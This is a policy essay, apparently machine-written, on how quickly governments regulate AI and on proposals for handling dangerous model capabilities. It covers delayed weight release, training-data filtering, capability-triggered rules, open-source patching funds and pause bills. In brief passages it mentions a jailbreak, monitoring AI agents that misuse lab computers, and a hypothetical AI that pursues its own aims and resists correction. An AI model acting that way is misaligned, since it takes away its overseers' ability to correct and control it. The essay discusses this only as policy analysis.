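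There is a reasonable case for making laws slowly, and the AI Act's history supports it. If Parliament and the governments had passed the 2021 draft within 18 months, Europe would have had a law without any duties for general-purpose models just as ChatGPT appeared. California gathered evidence in the year after the veto and then passed a narrower law, which has survived its first year. In both cases, legislators learned more about what they were regulating by waiting, which is one side of Collingridge's dilemma.

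But waiting doesn't guarantee that lawmakers use what they learn. Newsom objected that SB 1047 would have overlooked dangerous models that were cheap to train, yet SB 53 also relies on computing power and revenue thresholds, which a cheaper model such as GLM-5.3 may fall below. Europe could also have passed a law early and corrected it later, since it has now shown that it can correct one in eight months.

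The export directive is the best evidence that haste causes mistakes. Officials reacted within days to a jailbreak that gave users little they could not get elsewhere, and they cut off defenders as well as attackers.

| Measure | From | To | Time taken | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Proposal of the Act | Duties apply | 51 months | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill introduced | Law applies | About 22 months | Yes |
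| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced | Law applies | 12 months | Yes |
| EU amendments of 2026 | Proposal | In force | 8 months | Yes |
| China's generative AI rules | Draft | In force | 4 months | Yes |
| White House framework | Executive order | Finished text | About 2 months | No |
| CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 | Release of the weights | Finished assessment | 22 days | No |
| Export directive | Release of the models | Letter | 3 days | Yes |

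Officials also corrected this mistake within 18 days. They could not have undone the release of dangerous model weights, so the two kinds of error are not equally serious. But some bad rules continue to have effects after they are repealed. Web servers still accepted the short encryption keys required by the 1990s export rules fifteen years after those rules ended. A temporary block on a hosted service has much smaller lasting effects than a rule that engineers build into products.

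Legitimacy may be the better reason for going slowly. Companies and citizens can comment on a bill, and a court can review the statute. The directive to Anthropic came in a letter without detailed reasons. Earlier that year, the same government had designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute may have had nothing to do with the directive, but outsiders could not tell. The Ninth Circuit judges in Bernstein's encryption case had objected to similar features of the old licensing scheme, which had vague grounds for refusal and no court review.

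Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models under a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, welcomed the voluntary order of 2 June but also wanted the government to be able to block releases that threaten national security.

A statute is also harder to undo than an executive order. Trump cancelled Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office, and a later president could do the same to the June 2026 order.

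Defenders of long procedures tend to overlook their drawbacks. Long procedures give lobbyists more time, although quick ones can be influenced too, as when Sacks delayed an executive order with a telephone call. The people harmed by the wait are also rarely the ones who benefit from a careful text. It took 33 months after Stable Diffusion's release for the Take It Down Act to create a federal offence protecting adults whose faces appeared in sexual deepfakes, though little in its final wording needed that long to work out.

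Writing a law takes much longer than using it, but much of the argument treats the two as one process. In the June order, Trump disclaimed any power to require licences for AI models, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Ten days later Commerce required one, using the broad authority over exports that Congress had given it in a 2018 statute. Officials could act in three days only because that statute already existed. Their order was legally weak, largely because the legislators who wrote the statute had not been thinking about models that people use over the internet.

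## Proposals for closing the gaps, tested against the cases

Researchers, companies and campaigners have proposed measures designed specifically for AI, unlike the export power the Commerce Department used in June 2026. Each measure would move one of the five dates.

| Proposal | Date it would move |
|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | Defence in place, earlier |
| Delayed or staged release of weights | General availability, later |
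| Removing hazardous material from training data | General availability of one kind of knowledge, later |
| Safeguards that survive changes to the weights | First misuse, later |
| Rules triggered by a measured capability | Rule in force, earlier |
| Paid repair of open-source software | Defence in place, earlier |
| Slowing or pausing frontier development | First restricted capability, later |

### Restricting a capability or preparing for it

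Proposals to keep dangerous AI away from criminals often borrow from nuclear policy. In a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, governments would track advanced chips, labs would lock down the weights of dangerous models, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, responds in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She points out that training the best model costs more every year, while matching any given model costs less. A rule about the largest training runs affects a few companies, but a rule about models that could help a novice attack a power grid would have to cover more people each year. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces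 of it.

She still wants governments to act. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread an "adaptation buffer", which is close to what preparation time means here, and wants it used for defensive work. Her rough examples, which she offers as a non-expert, include training for the operators of critical infrastructure, plans for recovering from a large cyberattack, DNA screening and stockpiles of protective equipment. A modest delay before open release would lengthen the buffer, and so would better forecasts, because defenders could start before anyone had the capability.

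Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly made already downloaded models much better at hacking. Something close to that happened when Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training an existing base model further.

Bernardi and colleagues group defensive measures by the steps that lead to harm: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, a first harm follows, and then wider damage. Restrictions act on the first two steps and adaptation on the rest. Adaptation includes avoidance, which makes the harmful use harder or riskier, defence, which stops it from succeeding, and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. For the hospitals that WannaCry hit in 2017, avoidance would have meant a credible threat of prosecution for the criminals, defence would have meant installing Microsoft's patch or managing the firewall, and remedy would have meant having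 backups and a way to treat patients while the computers were down.

Remedy reduces the harm from an attack while the exposure window is open, but it doesn't change any of the five dates. It is therefore most valuable where nobody can close the window. For example, nobody can recall the image generators that people have downloaded, but a website can remove a fake nude within 48 hours.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also prefer preparation to restriction. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change the economy over decades because organisations need time to reorganise their work around it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only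 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that criminals can move faster, since an attacker can do harm without reorganising a company. They argue against restriction because it depends on a single chokepoint, which one leak or one cheaper training method could defeat, while defences spread across society would not all fail together. They also object to interventions that restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden toolmakers rather than criminals, and bypass normal lawmaking. The June export directive arguably did all three.

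Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption is a problem for their remedy, resilience, because hospitals adopt defences slowly too. English hospitals had 59 days to install a free patch before WannaCry. Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals and power grids as under-defended, and they blame governments that are bad at the ordinary work of passing laws, funding programmes and getting agencies to cooperate. If they are right about governments, resilience will arrive late, which is a good reason to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities somewhat as well. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

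### Early access for defenders

Early access lets defenders start sooner, but it does not shorten the work. It helped most when a few people could make the repair for everyone, as the makers of DNA-screening software did. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders a similar early warning about thousands of flaws, but by November 2026 open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of those reported to them.

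Telling more people early also makes a leak more likely, as PHP's maintainers found. A government that wanted to use early access well would therefore start with suppliers whose repairs reach many users automatically. Few hospitals write software, so they instead need staff to install updates and notice of which updates are urgent.

For more than five years, the NSA could have told Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but it had a reason not to. An early-access scheme that relies on the goodwill of whoever holds a capability, as Glasswing does, would not have changed that.

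### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers researchers a way to judge whether publishing a dangerous finding would help attackers more than defenders. The answer depends partly on how soon attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from each other. It also depends on whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread. Publication is most useful to attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but could not have made it themselves.

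Programmers can usually repair a flaw in a popular web browser within weeks, and automatic updates then deliver the repair to most users. Attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy protects users only for a while. A researcher who finds such a flaw should tell the browser's maker privately and publish once the update is out.

Suppose a researcher discovers what makes a virus spread more easily between people. Few attackers could make that discovery, but more might be able to use it. A vaccine could take years, if one is possible at all, and knowing about the danger does little to speed it up, so publishing would help attackers more than defenders. The researcher could still tell the few people who can act on the finding, such as vaccine developers and the companies that screen DNA orders.

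The field a finding comes from is an unreliable guide to how easily the weakness can be fixed. The weakness in DNA screening was a biological finding, but companies could patch it like a software flaw. Security flaws, meanwhile, can be hard to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier exposed the weakness in the Clipper chip, showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The PHP flaws fall in between, because the maintainers could repair them centrally but had no way to update millions of servers.

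Because of advances in AI since 2020, keeping a flaw secret now protects users for less time and publishing a patch is more dangerous, as the PHP and Firefox cases showed. Both changes favour telling the maker at once and delivering a fix as soon as possible after it becomes visible.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers to choose the publication policy they would want the whole field to follow. They reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same work.

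### Delaying or staging the release of weights

OpenAI tried staged release in February 2019, when it held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, compared OpenAI's wait of several months with the month or so that security researchers often wait before disclosing a software flaw.

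The comparison leaves out what the delay is for. A software company uses its month to write a patch, but nobody had an equivalent repair for fake news, so a longer wait would have achieved little. In the 2026 cases, defenders do have work to finish, and Z.ai's two weeks were too short to help them much. A three-month delay, with browser makers given the model from the first day, might have exposed the unpublished Firefox flaw used in every attack on the most recent versions.

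Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that releasing a model in stages also lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans while it still can. This works only if the model doesn't leak during the early stages. Stable Diffusion and Meta's Llama both leaked when only selected researchers were supposed to have them. A developer can avoid that risk by offering partial access through its own servers, without handing over the weights.

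Defenders of open weights reasonably reply that restrictions do the most harm to people who ask permission, such as small security teams. If a few closed models run everything, a weakness in one exposes all its users. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Windows. They also point out that programs that find certain flaws better than any human have been free for years, and that security defenders made them part of their everyday work.

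Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, adds that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue's claim is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web. The patching record supports Delangue's view for organisations with engineers to spare and Papadatos's for hospitals. But victims of sexual deepfakes gain no protection from having their own copy of the image generator. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly note that centrifuge blueprints don't help anyone build a bunker.

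### Removing hazardous material from training data

One proposal is to keep dangerous information out of a model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models from scratch with and without documents on dual-use biology. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a small classifier then checked them so that harmless ones could stay. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the removed topics and showed no measurable loss in other areas. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for more than ten times as long as models with earlier kinds of safeguard. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

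Removing whole documents from training data discards useful text and misses stray passages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, it was about as good as one trained with a thirtieth. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

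Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further in November by also training the model, at intervals, to do badly on some of the removed documents. Their largest model needed about 20 times as much extra training to regain the medical knowledge as one with filtering alone. It had about a billion parameters, so the trend would have to hold up to a model about 320 times larger to apply to GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion.

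Results for specialised biology tools are less encouraging. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn the patterns in proteins. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at everything else, but further training on the missing data restored the ability at modest cost. Such tools are usually small and openly available, so filtering their training data mainly stops people who lack the data or the skill to retrain a model.

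Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any safeguard built into open weights, so even the best safeguards can only make misuse take more work. The Centre for Future Generations still wants developers who publish weights to accept that building in safeguards is part of their responsibility.

Filtering suits biology better than coding. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because it works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training text. A model that has not read the specialist papers is unlikely to guess their contents. Hacking is harder to separate out because someone who can find a mistake in a program can often repair it or exploit it, and learns to do both from ordinary code. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive skills. A commenter on *Kyle O'Brien's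 Shortform* doubted that developers would try, since coding ability is one of the main commercial reasons for building these models.

GLM-5.3 is another reason for doubt, because filtering its pretraining data would not have prevented the gains from later training on tasks. Filtering could therefore delay the general availability of dangerous biological knowledge, but it would probably have done little to prevent the exploits of 2026.

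The method also has political uses. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same filters can remove historical events or unwelcome opinions, and that someone who manipulates public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. This is a real concern in countries that already tell chatbot providers what to leave out. Publishing the list of removed topics, but not the documents, would let outsiders see whether a developer had removed more than weapons information.

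### Rules triggered by a measured capability

The AI Act's duties apply from fixed dates, and its presumption of systemic risk depends on computing power. A rule could instead take effect when a model reaches a set score on a test of dangerous skills. This would address Governor Newsom's objection that cheap models can also be dangerous, because the rule would cover GLM-5.3 regardless of Z.ai's revenue or spending. Anthropic and OpenAI already tie their safeguards to what their models can do, but nobody outside the companies can enforce those commitments.

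A trigger might also give little warning, as GLM-5.3 shows. Z.ai's models rose from about 21 percent to 54 percent in two months on ExploitBench, which tests browser exploits. A duty that began at 50 percent would not have covered GLM-5.2 and would have applied to GLM-5.3 on the day Z.ai finished testing it. Open models would also have to be tested before release, but CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 only after its weights were public.

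Clymer and colleagues use capability thresholds in this way for AI that does AI research. They argue that a lab should be able to detect agents that misuse its computers by the time AI agents do most of its internal research. They describe the thresholds as communication tools, "not triggers for action", and warn that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

That preparation time makes it hard to decide where to set a trigger. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete grows roughly 34-fold in two years. For safeguards to be ready when models can complete a 20-hour attack, preparation would have to start when models can complete tasks of only about 35 minutes, which few legislators would consider dangerous. A workable law would need an early trigger that starts preparation and a later one that makes the safeguards compulsory.

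Because scores also depend on the tester's budget, the law would have to set a budget for each test. It would also have to cover open models, which the voluntary White House framework so far does not, according to The Next Web.

### Paying people to repair open-source software

On 28 May 2026 IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers to repair open-source software. The security company Chainguard announced its own plan the same day, with $50 million and 100 engineers. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) describes both as clearing houses. A company that finds a flaw in software it uses can report it there instead of writing its own fix or disclosing the flaw publicly. Engineers prepare and test a patch with help from AI, and Lightwell also offers it to the volunteers who run the project. If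 they turn it down, Lightwell keeps the patch up to date for its customers.

This addresses the shortage that Glasswing exposed. Lightwell's planned workforce is more than four engineers for each reported flaw that maintainers had not patched by November. But maintainers still have to review the fixes others send, and Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat told TechTarget that they were already "buried" in automatically generated patches. Lightwell therefore plans to have people the maintainers know present the fixes.

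Paid help would probably have mattered most for PHP. A few more experienced engineers might have fixed the underlying weakness in the two years before three teams using AI rediscovered it.

Payment would not have helped with WannaCry, because Microsoft had already written the patch. Hellekson estimates that even Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to install a critical patch. Lightwell also sells its service by subscription, and its first eleven partners are all banks or payment companies. Everyone benefits from a patch if the original project accepts it, but only paying customers get it if the project declines. Public money could extend the same service to hospitals and town councils, which have less to spend and more trouble updating.

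### Slowing or pausing frontier development

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Congress had not passed it by early December, and it will lapse in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

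The best argument for a pause is that the other proposals all assume defenders could protect people if they had enough time. That assumption may not hold for an AI system that is more capable than its makers, pursues its own aims and resists correction, because nobody knows how to repair the damage it could cause. Advocates of a pause think developers will build such a system before they learn to control it, and that the first serious mistake could leave no chance to recover. They therefore think the only date worth changing is when the first restricted capability appears.

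Toner concedes part of this. She limits her argument to misuse, which societies have long experience of handling, and is much less confident that adaptation would work against machines smarter than people. She is still wary of open-ended controls. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), she criticises some safety proposals using a contrast between "dynamism" and "stasis" borrowed from the writer Virginia Postrel. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise of a pause. They expect people to keep control of advanced AI, and think drastic measures would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. None of the nine cases can settle this disagreement, because in all of them the danger came from people.

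A year-long pause might also let open-source maintainers catch up a little with their backlog, but it would not slow the spread of existing capabilities. If only American labs paused, open-weight developers in China would reach the same level in about four to seven months, if the measured lags held. The next dangerous capability might then appear first in a model that anyone could download, leaving no time to prepare.

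A joint pause would be difficult, but perhaps easier to verify than stopping the spread of a finished model. Toner notes that training a frontier model can take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so export controls are more realistic against frontier training than against someone with eight chips in a basement. A training centre of that size is like the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which was too large to hide, while a downloaded model is more like a small centrifuge plant. But Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.2 without training a new base model, so a treaty that counted only the largest training runs could have allowed GLM-5.3.
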